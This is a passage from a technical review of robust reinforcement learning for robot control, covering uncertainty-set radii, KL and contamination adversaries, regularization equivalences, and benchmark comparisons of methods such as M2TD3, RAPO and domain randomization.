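Huang and colleagues warn that sets with equal radii may not allow comparable perturbations. They also point out that total variation and Wasserstein sets allow next states that the nominal environment never produces, while KL and chi-square sets only let the adversary reweight the possible ones. In a deterministic simulator, the adversary therefore cannot change the next state under a KL or chi-square limit, however large the radius. Under a total variation limit, it can cause sudden jumps to any state. A Wasserstein limit is closer to a norm ball, but it restricts the average displacement, not the largest, so the adversary can still move the robot very far with a small probability.

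### Small radii over long horizons

The contamination set has the simplest target. With probability 1 − δ the next state comes from the nominal environment, and with probability δ it is the worst state there is:

y = r + γ[(1 − δ)E[V(s′)] + δ min V]

The minimum is over all states. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) gives the expression in square brackets for tasks without discounting, but it also applies to discounted ones. The expression is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single stored next state gives an unbiased estimate of it, which isn't true of most robust targets. In the paper's guarantees, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs for contamination sets, and with the square of that number for total variation and Wasserstein sets.

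Consider a robot that earns 1 at every step until something knocks it over. The fallen state is absorbing, meaning that the robot never leaves it, and its value is 0. Nothing knocks the robot over in the nominal environment. Its value while standing satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − δ)V, so

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99, this gives:

| δ | Value while standing | Chance of standing for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
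| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.003% |

If the adversary can make the robot fall with a probability of 1% at every step, the robot falls after 100 steps on average. The radius δ should therefore be compared with 1 − γ. The value halves when δ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.999. With δ fixed at 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the nominal value from 100 to 1,000, but the robust value only from 50 to 91.

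In the same formula, the term γδ min V is identical for every state and action, so it can't affect which action is best. The rest of the formula describes an ordinary task with discount factor γ(1 − δ) instead of γ. The agent's caution therefore consists of discounting future rewards more heavily. For example, training with γ = 0.99 against a contamination set of radius 0.05 produces the same policy as ordinary training with γ = 0.9405.

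Suppose the robot can either earn 1 per step where it is, or walk for 20 steps without reward to a place where it earns 2 per step. With γ = 0.99 and no adversary, walking is worth 164 and staying is worth 100. With δ = 0.05, walking is worth 9.9 and staying 16.8. Staying becomes the better choice once δ exceeds about 0.024, although the adversary threatens both options equally. The adversary makes the agent favor earlier rewards, which helps against a real risk of sudden failure but not against changes such as a heavier torso.

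The set also permits physically impossible transitions, such as a robot in mid-stride lying on its back one time step later. When states are continuous, an algorithm has to search for min V, and the critic's errors again push the minimum down, though the weight δ keeps the effect small in any single target.

### The limit as a penalty on variation

For many sets, an algorithm can compute the effect of the worst probabilities on the target directly, as a penalty, without searching for those probabilities. Machine learning researchers call such a penalty regularization. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) established this link first for uncertain rewards and then for uncertain transitions.

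Rewards are the easier case. Suppose the adversary may add a noise vector of length at most α to the rewards of all actions in a state. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the value then falls at each step by α times the length of the policy's vector of action probabilities. An agent that always takes the same action has a probability vector of length 1 and loses α. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions has a vector of length 0.5 and loses half as much, because the adversary has to spread its noise over four rewards. The entropy bonus in algorithms such as SAC also corresponds to a set of uncertain rewards, though a somewhat artificial one that changes with the policy.

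Uncertain transitions add a second penalty, which depends on the values themselves. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, give it for an adversary that adds a noise vector of length at most β to the next-state probabilities of each state and action:

y = r + γE[V(s′)] − γβ × spread(V)

The spread measures how much V varies between states, and its exact form depends on the norm used to limit the noise. In one example, four states are worth 100, 100, 90 and 50, and β = 0.1.

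| Measure of the noise | Spread of V | In the example | Loss (β × spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Half the gap between highest and lowest value | 25 | 2.5 |
| Root of the sum of squared changes | Root of the summed squared deviations from the mean | 41 | 4.1 |
| Largest single change | Sum of the top half minus sum of the bottom half | 60 | 6.0 |

In the first row, the changes in probability may add up to 0.1, so the adversary takes 0.05 from a state worth 100 and adds it to the one worth 50. This lowers the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

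The penalty contains the spread of V because probabilities have to add up to 1. The adversary must take any probability it adds to one next state from another, so it can only exploit differences in value. Derman and colleagues did not impose this condition, and their penalty contains the size of V instead of its spread. In the example, their penalty under the second measure would be 17.5 instead of 4.1, and adding 1,000 to every value would increase it further. Kumar and colleagues call the earlier assumption unrealistic because it allows "probabilities" that don't sum to 1. Their own formula requires the radius to be small enough that no probability becomes negative.

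If β is the same everywhere and the noise may involve every state, the penalty is the same for every state and action. In a task that never ends, such a constant penalty lowers the values without changing any decision. The robust values are then exactly the nominal ones minus γβ × spread(V)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, β = 0.01 and the first measure, the four values in the example fall from 100, 100, 90 and 50 to about 75, 75, 65 and 25, but the agent acts as it would have without an adversary.

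The penalty affects behavior only if it differs between situations. It differs when the designer sets different radii for different states and actions, or when the adversary may only use next states that are physically possible. Kumar and colleagues recommend the second restriction because noise should not cause impossible transitions. Under this restriction, the penalty depends on the spread among the states the robot can reach from its current state, so it is large at the edge of a cliff and nearly zero in an open field. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a 2023 follow-up, keeps the same penalty and notes that a radius of zero recovers ordinary value iteration.

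This approach is practical because an algorithm can estimate the spread from batches of predicted values, using data only from the nominal environment. But the spread includes both real differences between states and the network's errors. If all states are equally good and the critic's errors are random, the penalty is still positive. The gap between the highest and lowest predictions is especially sensitive to error, because the two most extreme errors determine it.

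### A limit on the KL divergence

A KL limit of ε is a common choice in theory, and it leads to a one-dimensional problem. Searching directly means choosing a probability for every possible next state. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use an equivalent form, called the dual, in which the search is over one number τ, the temperature:

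lowest average = max over τ ≥ 0 of [ −τ log E[exp(−V(s′)/τ)] − τε ]

The expectation is over next states from the nominal environment. The worst distribution is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by exp(−V(s′)/τ) and the results rescaled to sum to 1, so bad outcomes gain weight. A high temperature τ leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, and a low one puts nearly all of the weight on the worst outcome. The best τ is the one at which the reweighted distribution exactly reaches the limit ε.

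In the example with next states worth 100 and 50 and ε = 0.1, the best temperature τ is about 44. The probability of the bad state rises from 0.10 to 0.26. The first term of the formula is 91.6 and the second subtracts 4.4, which gives the 87.2 in the table above. The temperature has the units of value, so if all rewards double, the best τ doubles too. The sampling method of Wang, Gadot and colleagues, which favors bad next states during data collection, uses the same exponential weights, but the designer sets the temperature directly. A fixed temperature makes the adversary stronger as the values grow during training, while a fixed ε does not.

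For a small ε, the loss is approximately

√(2ε) × standard deviation of V(s′)

so it shrinks only with the square root of the limit. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the loss per step by a factor of 10, not 100. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.001 still costs about 4.4 standard deviations over a long horizon, if the variation between next states is the same everywhere. As with the spread, errors in the critic count as variation. If the next states are equally good and the predictions have independent normal errors, a limit of 0.16 takes about as much off the target as the minimum of two independent critics does.

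Sampling has the opposite effect. Kim and Sreenath point out that the first term is too high on average when the formula uses only m sampled next states, because a small sample often misses the rare bad outcomes that matter most. A KL-robust critic can therefore underestimate the danger in the environment while its own noise makes it too pessimistic, and the two errors may partly cancel.

### When the limit stops mattering

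Several algorithms skip the temperature and use the lowest of m sampled next-state values. In KL terms this is a very strong adversary. Choosing the worst of m equally likely samples with certainty multiplies its probability by m, so the KL divergence is log m (natural logarithm), which is 1.1 for 3 samples and 2.8 for 16. If ε is smaller than log m, the hard minimum exceeds the limit and the target is lower than the designer intended. Measured against a continuous distribution of next states instead of the m samples, the divergence is infinite.

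Kim and Sreenath use this calculation to argue against the hard minimum in general. The argument is sound if the designer wants a KL guarantee. But Mankowitz and colleagues, who take the lowest-valued of three simulators' next states, never set a KL limit, and their agent is robust to the three simulators they chose. The calculation still shows that adding samples strengthens the adversary even if the radius stays the same.

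At the other end, a KL limit can become so large that raising it has no further effect. The most that a KL adversary can do is to pick the worst next state that the nominal environment can produce. If that state has a nominal probability of p, picking it with certainty takes a divergence of log(1/p). Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that once ε reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the model, only the worst reachable next state counts, everywhere. In the two-state example, log(1/0.1) is about 2.3:

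| KL limit ε | Lowest average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 |
| 0.01 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 65.5 |
| 2.3 or more | 50.0 |

Once the size limit passes that point, the probabilities no longer matter. An accident with a one-in-a-million probability counts as much as one that happens half the time, so an agent trained this way avoids any action that could possibly end badly.

The limit also affects how much data an accurate critic needs. Wang, Bastian and colleagues study this for a finite number of states and a simulator that the algorithm can query for any state and action. Robust learning needs about as many samples as ordinary learning when ε is at most the smaller of (1 − γ)² and p_min. At γ = 0.99, (1 − γ)² is only 0.0001. For limits between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min), some tasks need at least εe^ε/(1 − γ) times as much data as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.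 This factor grows with the limit and is about 270 at ε = 1 and γ = 0.99. Above log(1/p_min), the amount of data needed no longer depends on the accuracy required, because the algorithm only has to see every reachable next state once. In the middle range, a larger limit both lowers the true robust value and makes it harder to estimate, so a drop in the critic's predictions usually reflects both a lower true value and estimation error.

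### RAPO: a KL budget in a deep method

Kim and Sreenath put the dual form into a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), in April 2026. It builds on PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from fresh data and whose critic V takes only the state as input. One round runs as follows:

1. The agent collects a batch of records in the nominal environment.
2. For each state and action, the algorithm draws m next states from an ensemble of K deterministic simulators with different masses, friction coefficients and so on. The ensemble supplies the randomness that a KL adversary needs.
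3. A small network predicts the inverse temperature η = 1/τ for that state and action, and a bisection search adjusts η to the KL budget ε.
4. The algorithm computes the target y = r + γ[−(1/η) log(mean of exp(−ηV(s′))) − ε/η], and PPO updates the actor and critic with it.
5. The algorithm scores each simulator by the average predicted value of its next states and raises the weight of those with low scores, within a second KL budget.

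The pseudocode in the paper's main text includes the last term of the target, −ε/η, but the more detailed version in the appendix omits it. In the two-state example, this term lowers the target by 4.4, more than the rest of the formula does. Without it, the target is the value under a softer adversary, which is penalized for each deviation from the nominal environment instead of being held to a fixed budget. Omitting the term also suits the training of the small network better. That training adjusts η to lower the target and penalizes it for exceeding the budget. With the term included, the target falls without limit as η approaches zero, so the training would push η away from the budget.

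The first budget limits the reweighting of next states, and the second limits the reweighting of simulators. Kim and Sreenath show that the sum of the two budgets bounds the total KL divergence if the first budget counts whole trajectories. However, the algorithm applies the first budget at every step. By their conversion, a budget of ε per step can add up to ε/(1 − γ) over a trajectory, which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

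They also bound how far the value can fall:

nominal value − robust value ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) × (highest value − lowest value) × √(2ε)

From this they conclude that nominal performance degrades "only at a controlled" rate, and they call ε a knob for trading performance against robustness. At γ = 0.99, though, the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.00005, because for larger ε it exceeds the whole range of possible values.

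How the size limit behaves in practice is unknown, because the paper gives no values for either budget and no experiment that varies them. The experiments vary the number of simulators and samples instead. Going from 4 to 16 simulators raised the normalized return on all four walking and running tasks, for example from 0.50 to 0.62 on Ant, and 32 simulators did about as well as 16. Other experiments remove one component at a time. When the researchers replaced the small network with a direct numerical search for η, robustness got worse. They attribute this to the limited number of search steps. That explanation is not very convincing, because the full method also uses a bisection search, which halves its error at every step. The two versions may have had different effective budgets.

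Kim and Sreenath tested each quadrotor policy with a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, both twice the largest training value, and with stronger random forces. RAPO's average tracking error was 9.4 cm, against 14.6 cm for PPO with domain randomization and 18.2 cm for plain PPO. RAPO never crashed, while PPO with domain randomization crashed in 12% of episodes and plain PPO in 40%. Under training conditions the three were almost equal, at 7.6, 7.8 and 7.5 cm. The errors cover only episodes without a crash, which makes the methods that crashed look better than they were.

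RAPO is also one of the few methods for which researchers have plotted the critic's values across a range of environments. They scaled one physical parameter at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value and tracked the critic's predictions during training. With RAPO, the lowest values rose steadily over the whole range. Without reweighting the simulators, they stayed low outside the middle of the range. The plots contain only the critic's own predictions, so they can't show whether the critic was right. They also cover a single budget, so they can't show how much of the original drop the budget caused.

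### Finding a workable size

Schott and colleagues varied the limit, ε, which is how far the attack may shift the cars at each step. Their main test is the driving task, in which the agent's car has to go fast on a four-lane highway without hitting anyone. All agents trained for 1 million steps in light traffic. Most of them then trained for 2 million more steps under one kind of attack, still in light traffic, and the researchers tested them in traffic twice as dense. They repeated this for a range of ε values, with five random seeds per setting.

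EACN's gain peaked at ε = 0.05, where its agents matched or slightly beat those trained in the dense traffic. The other adversaries worked best with other size limits. The best ε was 0.1 for fictitious self-play, a variant of adversarial training in which the adversary mixes its latest strategy with an average of its earlier ones so that the agent doesn't specialize against a single opponent. With that limit, the agent drove 1,600 m in the dense traffic. It drove 2,000 m when the researchers also rewarded the adversary for keeping its disturbances small, but this was still well short of EACN's distance. A size limit that works for one adversary is thus a poor guide for another, even in the same game and units, because adversaries differ in how much damage they do within the same limit.

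Schott and colleagues also tested each adversary on an agent that had not been trained against attacks. At small ε, EACN did more damage than the trained adversaries, and at large ε it did less. Their explanation for the small-ε result is that a weak push changes the reward less than the ordinary randomness of traffic does, so an adversary that learns from rewards can hardly tell which pushes work. EACN avoids this problem because it takes the direction of its push from the critic's gradient. At large ε, the trained adversaries' ability to plan ahead outweighs this advantage.

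Another reason an agent learns little under a small limit is that nearly everything it experiences could have happened in the nominal environment. With a large limit, the other cars jump around in ways that no real traffic does, and the agent trains on situations it will never encounter. A large limit also reduces the weight of future rewards. In the contamination example with δ = 0.1, a reward 20 steps away counts for 10% of an immediate one, compared with 82% without contamination, so the actor has almost no incentive to prepare for later events. If the adversary is strong enough to make the agent fail whatever it does, all actions have nearly the same value and the actor has nothing to learn from.

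Between the two extremes, the researchers had to find the best size limit ε by grid search, training a new agent for each value. They chose it by performance in dense traffic, which stands for the unknown real world in their setup. A designer who can't test in the real environment couldn't have made that choice, and shouldn't expect a guessed limit to match EACN's peak performance at 0.05. Theory offers little help with the choice. Huang and colleagues describe the radius as a model parameter and say explicitly that it isn't a claim that the set contains the real environment.

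## Wide and narrow ranges compared

Tuning a single radius, as Schott and colleagues did, shows which limit gives the best score on one test, but not how the learned policy changes as the range widens. Tanabe and colleagues come close to testing this, because two of their 19 tasks repeat another task but with a shorter range.

### The same robots with shorter ranges

HalfCheetah 1 and Small HalfCheetah 1 use the same running robot, and the floor friction is unknown in both. They differ only in the highest friction the range allows. Hopper 1 and Small Hopper 1 form a similar pair. The table gives the ranges, with the means and standard errors of the returns over 10 training runs.

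| Task | Friction range | Nominal friction | Worst-case return, M2TD3 | Worst-case return, domain randomization | Average return, M2TD3 | Average return, domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.4 | 3,140 ± 100 | 3,190 ± 80 | 3,890 ± 60 | 5,930 ± 180 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.4 | 5,270 ± 120 | 6,760 ± 180 | 6,000 ± 150 | 8,110 ± 170 |
| Hopper 1 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 621 ± 45 | 528 ± 255 | 2,680 ± 110 | 2,570 ± 150 |
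| Small Hopper 1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 1.0 | 2,880 ± 320 | 3,420 ± 110 | 2,960 ± 310 | 3,440 ± 100 |

The "small" ranges are still large. Small HalfCheetah 1 runs from 0.25 to 7.5 times the nominal friction. Even so, cutting off the top of each range had a big effect. Removing frictions between 3.0 and 4.0 more than doubled the worst-case return of domain randomization on HalfCheetah.

Domain randomization beats M2TD3 in both worst-case and average return on the two narrow ranges. Its worst-case lead is 1,490 on Small HalfCheetah 1, about seven standard errors of the difference, and 540 on Small Hopper 1, only about 1.6 standard errors. SoftM2TD3, a variant of M2TD3 with a softer minimum, also loses to domain randomization on both tasks.

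This is surprising because domain randomization is not designed to raise the worst case. An exact max-min method could not lose this comparison, because if a randomized policy earns 6,760 in its worst environment, the best cautious policy for that range earns at least 6,760 too. M2TD3's worst-case return must therefore be at least 1,490 below that of the best cautious policy. Tanabe and colleagues draw the same conclusion and list the result as a limitation of their method. They suspect that max-min optimization is less stable than optimizing an average, and that a policy with a high average return also has a high worst case when its return changes little over the range.

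This explanation is easier to check if the worst-case return is split into the average return minus a shortfall. On HalfCheetah 1, M2TD3's average return is 2,040 lower than domain randomization's, but its shortfall is 1,990 smaller (750 against 2,740), so the two methods roughly tie in the worst case. On Small HalfCheetah 1, M2TD3's average is lower by a similar amount, 2,110, but its shortfall is only 620 smaller, so its worst-case return is about 1,490 lower. The narrow range left much less shortfall for M2TD3 to reduce.

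The explanation fits the Hopper pair less well. M2TD3 lost nothing on average on the wide range but 480 on the narrow one. The randomized policy's shortfall on the narrow range was only 20, so an adversary had little left to improve.

Tanabe and colleagues also trained ordinary TD3 only in the nominal environment and tested it on the same ranges. On Small Hopper 1 it had a worst-case return of 2,840 ± 220 and an average return of 2,970 ± 210, nearly the same as M2TD3, so training against an adversary did not help there. On Small HalfCheetah 1 its worst-case return was 30 ± 110, compared with more than 5,000 for both robust methods. Whether a range is narrow enough to ignore depends on the robot, and testing an ordinary policy over the range is a quick way to find out.

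### What caution costs on the wide ranges

On the other 17 tasks, M2TD3 has the higher worst-case return in 13 and domain randomization in 4. Seven of M2TD3's leads exceed twice the standard error of the difference, and none of domain randomization's do. But domain randomization has the higher average return on 11 of the 17 tasks, and M2TD3 on 6.

These counts suggest a trade-off between worst-case and average return, but on most tasks there isn't one. M2TD3 is ahead on both measures on six tasks, including Hopper 1 and Hopper 2, and domain randomization is ahead on both on four. The designer has to choose between the two measures only on the remaining seven:

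| Task | M2TD3's gain in worst-case return | M2TD3's loss in average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 330 | 740 |
| Ant 2 | 2,490 | 880 |
| Ant 3 | 420 | 960 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 490 | 1,440 |
| Hopper 3 | 74 | 650 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 299 | 305 |
| Walker 3 | 620 | 210 |

The trade-off between worst-case and average return varies widely across tasks. For each point of average return it loses, M2TD3 gains almost three points in the worst case on Ant 2 but only about a third of a point on HalfCheetah 2. A designer who wants a guarantee might accept either trade-off, but should first know how much average return it loses.

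Zouitine and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with their own code, building every method on TD3 and training each for 5 million steps on the three-parameter ranges. They scaled the scores so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. Averaged over five robots, domain randomization scored 0.52 in worst-case return and 1.68 in average return. M2TD3 led in the worst case on every robot except HalfCheetah, where domain randomization scored 1.07. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is well balanced whatever its mass and friction, so it has little need for a conservative value function.

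In the same experiments, RARL's worst-case return was 0.33 higher than ordinary TD3's, but its average return was 0.30 lower. Training against an adversary can therefore leave a policy worse than an ordinary one in most of the environments it was meant to handle. Results varied widely between seeds, however. On the humanoid, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 ± 3.3, which is too uncertain to rank any of the methods.

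### Adding a second and third parameter

A range also gets wider when more parameters vary. Ant 1 varies the torso mass of the four-legged robot from 0.1 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 0.33. Ant 2 adds the mass of the front left leg, from 0.01 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 0.04. Ant 3 adds the front right leg with the same limits and a nominal value of 0.06. The front left leg can weigh up to 75 times its nominal mass, far beyond any manufacturing error.

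| Task | Measure | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | TD3, nominal environment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | Worst-case return | 3,840 | 3,510 | 2,220 |
| Ant 2 | Worst-case return | 4,130 | 1,640 | 1,590 |
| Ant 3 | Worst-case return | 100 | −320 | −99 |
| Ant 1 | Average return | 4,510 | 5,250 | 2,760 |
| Ant 2 | Average return | 5,440 | 6,320 | 2,280 |
| Ant 3 | Average return | 2,660 | 3,620 | 316 |

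With the second parameter, the worst-case return of domain randomization fell by more than half, although its average return rose. Random sampling probably explains part of the fall, because it rarely visits the corners of a range with several dimensions. Suppose the worst environments lie in the outermost tenth of every interval and all episodes last 1,000 steps. Then about 200 episodes in Ant 1's 2 million training steps would take place in those environments, compared with about 40 in Ant 2's 4 million steps and about 5 in Ant 3's 5 million. M2TD3's sampler avoids this problem by drawing more episodes near the candidates for the worst case.

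With the third parameter, every method failed in the worst case. M2TD3's policies had an average return of 2,660 but a worst-case return of only 100, which is very low for a robot whose return is in the thousands when it walks. The actor may learn as little from an adversary that keeps finding such environments as it does from an overly large radius, and training on them then doesn't improve the policy in other environments.

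In the table, the rise in M2TD3's worst-case return from Ant 1 to Ant 2 should be interpreted with caution. Ant 2's range includes every environment in Ant 1, so its best achievable worst case cannot be higher. The most likely reason for the rise is that the Ant 2 policies trained for twice as many steps.

### A harder test or a worse policy?

Tanabe and colleagues test each policy on the range it trained on, so widening the range changes both the policy and the test. A lower score can come from either change.

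The ordinary TD3 policies, which never trained on any range, show how much a wider test range alone can lower return. Their worst-case return falls from 2,840 on Small Hopper 1 to 400 on Hopper 1, a drop of 2,440. Between the same two tasks, M2TD3 drops by 2,259 and domain randomization by 2,892. The extra friction between 2.0 and 3.0 could account for nearly all of these two drops without any change in the quality of the policies. But the policies trained on the wide range may have learned a slower gait that lowers their return at ordinary friction too. The published scores can't separate these explanations, because nobody tested the wide-range policies on the narrow range.

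A table with one row per training range and one column per test range shows which scores are missing. The figures here are invented.

| Trained on | Worst-case return, friction 0.1 to 2.0 | Worst-case return, friction 0.1 to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.1 to 2.0 | 2,900 | 300 |
| Friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 1,500 | 600 |

Training on the wide range instead of the narrow one lowers the score by 1,400 on the narrow test and raises it by 300 on the wide test. The narrow and wide policies score 2,900 and 600 on their own ranges, but this 2,300 gap overstates the effect of training because it also includes the difference between the tests.

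Task names can hide the same problem. Zouitine and colleagues use the name HalfCheetah 1 for a friction range of 0.1 to 3.0, which Tanabe and colleagues call Small HalfCheetah 1, reserving HalfCheetah 1 for a different range. Domain randomization had worst-case returns of 6,760 and 3,190 on the two ranges, so comparing scores from the two papers by task name could be off by about a factor of two.

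The test grid also affects the average return. The ten frictions in HalfCheetah 1 are equally spaced from 0.1 to 4.0, so one lies below the nominal 0.4 and nine lie above it. A policy could therefore lose much of its return at the nominal setting without changing its reported score.

### The fixed-grid test

To separate the two effects, researchers can train on several ranges and then test every policy on one grid. For the friction of HalfCheetah, the procedure could look like this:

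1. Choose nested ranges around the nominal value, for example 0.4 alone, 0.32 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 1.6. Equal ratios above and below the nominal value keep the ranges centered.
2. Train each method on each range with the same networks, the same number of steps and several seeds. Keep the learning curves, since a wide range may simply need more training.
3. Freeze the policies and run all of them on the same frictions: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.32, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. This grid contains the nominal setting and the edges of every range, plus one point below and one above all the ranges.
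4. Train a specialist policy at each extreme friction alone. Its return shows how much reward is available there.
5. Plot the return of every policy against friction, and compare policies only at the same points.

The plot gives more information than a single worst-case score. The gap at a friction of 0.4 between the policies trained on the widest and narrowest ranges is the performance lost to caution under normal conditions. If the narrow-range policy fails at 1.6 and the wide-range policy doesn't, the wide range made the policy more robust. If both fail at 3.2 while the specialist does well, the ranges were too narrow for that friction. If the specialist also fails, the environment is close to impossible, and including it in the range would only let the adversary lower the values.

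The same runs help explain a drop in the critic's predictions after training on a wide range. If the return at the nominal friction also falls, the policy has changed. If that return stays the same, the drop comes from harsher conditions or critic error, and comparing the predictions with sampled returns can distinguish the two.

No study described here carries out the whole test, but three recent ones carry out parts of it.

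### Four perturbation levels on a humanoid

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the perturbations on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their attacker is a second network that receives the robot's state as input. It can falsify the walking policy's observations, alter the policy's actions and scale the motor gains and torques, so it combines attacks on observations with changes to the dynamics. The attacker is rewarded when the robot falls, tilts or shakes.

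The comparison is between a persistent attacker, which perturbs the robot at every step, and a critical attacker, which chooses at each step whether to attack and incurs a penalty λ each time it does. The critical attacker mostly leaves the robot alone on flat ground and attacks when the robot starts to climb stairs.

To test whether searching for perturbations matters, they gave random perturbations and the critical attacker the same limits. The table shows how often policies completed the task.

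| Training | Success under random perturbations | Success under the critical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Critical attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A policy can look almost perfectly robust or completely fragile within the same range, depending on how the perturbations are chosen. A range's limits are therefore a poor measure of how hard the training was.

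Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the attacker's limits by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and trained walking policies at each level. They tested each policy at its own training level, which has the flaw described above, and also without perturbation, which is the nominal column of the fixed-grid test. Without perturbation, policies trained against the persistent attacker performed worse as the training level rose, and they declined more than policies trained with domain randomization. Critical attacks caused a slower decline.

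The researchers attribute the loss to the constant attacks, which keep the robot in states it would rarely visit otherwise during training and teach it to move defensively all the time. This explanation matches the HalfCheetah results, where M2TD3 lost about 2,000 points of average return on either range. It also suggests that a wide range doesn't have to cause a loss at low perturbation, because the critical attacker had the same limits and did less damage.

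Attacking less often helps only up to a point. In a task where the robot imitates recorded human motions, raising the attack penalty λ from 0.001 to about 0.1 reduced the number of attacks and improved the policy. At higher values, up to 10, the attacker did too little for the policy to learn from.

The researchers compared critical attacks with domain randomization on the real robot, using five kinds of terrain and 20 attempts on each. The policy trained against critical attacks climbed the stairs 17 times and the randomized policy 9 times. On grass, they succeeded 19 and 16 times, respectively. This comparison did not include the persistent attacker, so its loss at low perturbation was shown only in simulation.

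### Just outside the training range

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, studied the effect of a test range slightly wider than the training range. Their robot, TOCABI, is a 180 cm humanoid that weighs about 100 kg.

A robot's equations of motion can be rewritten so that every changed parameter appears as an extra torque at the joints. A heavier link, for example, acts like a torque that opposes the link's acceleration. In this form, domain randomization adds torques, but only those that the simulator's parameters can produce. It can't produce the effect of a springy joint if the simulator has no setting for one.

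Their alternative produces the torques with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. The algorithm draws new random weights at the start of each episode and never trains them, so no adversary searches for a worst case. Joint torques are limited to 50 Nm and forces on the robot's base to 80 N, and half of the parallel simulations have no such perturbations. The critic receives the current perturbation as an input, for much the same reason that M2TD3's critic receives ω.

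The researchers compared the method with domain randomization and with random force injection, which adds random torques that don't depend on the robot's state. In 2,048 parallel 20-second simulations, each robot had to walk forward at 0.4 m/s. They tested the robots first with the randomization ranges from training, then with ranges 10% wider.

| Method | Success, training ranges | Success, ranges 10% wider |
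|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% |

Widening the test range by 10% raised the number of failures under domain randomization from 120 to 216, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the limits of the training range. State-dependent torques kept a much higher success rate, although their failures rose from 6 to 33, a larger relative increase. The wider test also varied the ground friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times the nominal value. The domain randomization baseline had already trained on 0.6 to 1.4 times the default friction, although the researchers describe the test range as well outside the training limits.

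The methods differed more clearly when test conditions were further from training. With springs added to the joints, which none of the policies had been trained on, and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the policy trained with state-dependent torques walked at 0.36 m/s, while the randomized one made no progress. But the randomized policy was a weak baseline, since it had reached only 0.42 m/s with normal joints, against 0.83 m/s for the other. On the real robot, all three methods tracked speed commands about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, the domain randomization policies from every training seed fell, while those trained with the new method all stayed up.

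These results suggest that designers can change more than the width of the parameter range. Applying torques that no simulator setting can produce gave policies robustness that varying masses and frictions did not, without reducing performance under nominal conditions.

### RobustRLlib: one grid for many methods

Chen and colleagues come closest to the fixed-grid test. Their October 2026 library, RobustRLlib, has 273 perturbation settings, and 220 of them form a common grid for 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms. The grid includes the nominal setting of each factor. The researchers train each algorithm with its usual procedure on five seeds, freeze it and run it for 20 episodes in each setting.

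For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, the grid scales gravity, body shape or motor strength at four levels of severity. The mildest level uses 0.9 and 1.1 times the nominal value, and the most severe uses 0.6 and 1.4 times. Domain randomization trains on these robots with factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so the mildest level is at the edge of its training range and the other three are outside it.

Scores run from roughly 0 for a reference such as a random policy to 100 for a good policy. The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones at every level. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the most severe, where both groups scored much lower and robustness would be most useful.

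The lead also overstates what robust training adds, because some robust algorithms build on stronger base learners than others. Chen and colleagues also compared the algorithms with their own base learners. Methods that perturb the simulator during training, such as RARL and domain randomization, gained 6.6 points (interval 3.8 to 9.6). Methods that learn from a fixed dataset gained between −0.1 and 3.8 points, depending on the family.

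Each method has only one training range per task, so the grid shows how well a policy performs outside its range but not how a wider range would have changed the results. Domain randomization with factors from 0.6 to 1.4 might do much better at the severe level and worse at the nominal one, but nobody has run that comparison on this grid.

The library also lists which kind of change each method targets. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't reliably predict where it does best, though they don't give a rate. Their online results, for methods that can train in the simulator, support the milder conclusion that a stated target is at best a reason to try a method. Domain randomization built on SAC was best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and also under delays. A method trained against false observations was best under false observations and also under altered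 actions. No method in the library targets delays or altered actions, so stated targets couldn't have predicted the best method there. For changed dynamics and false observations, a method with the matching target was best, but RARL also targets dynamics and was not the best there.

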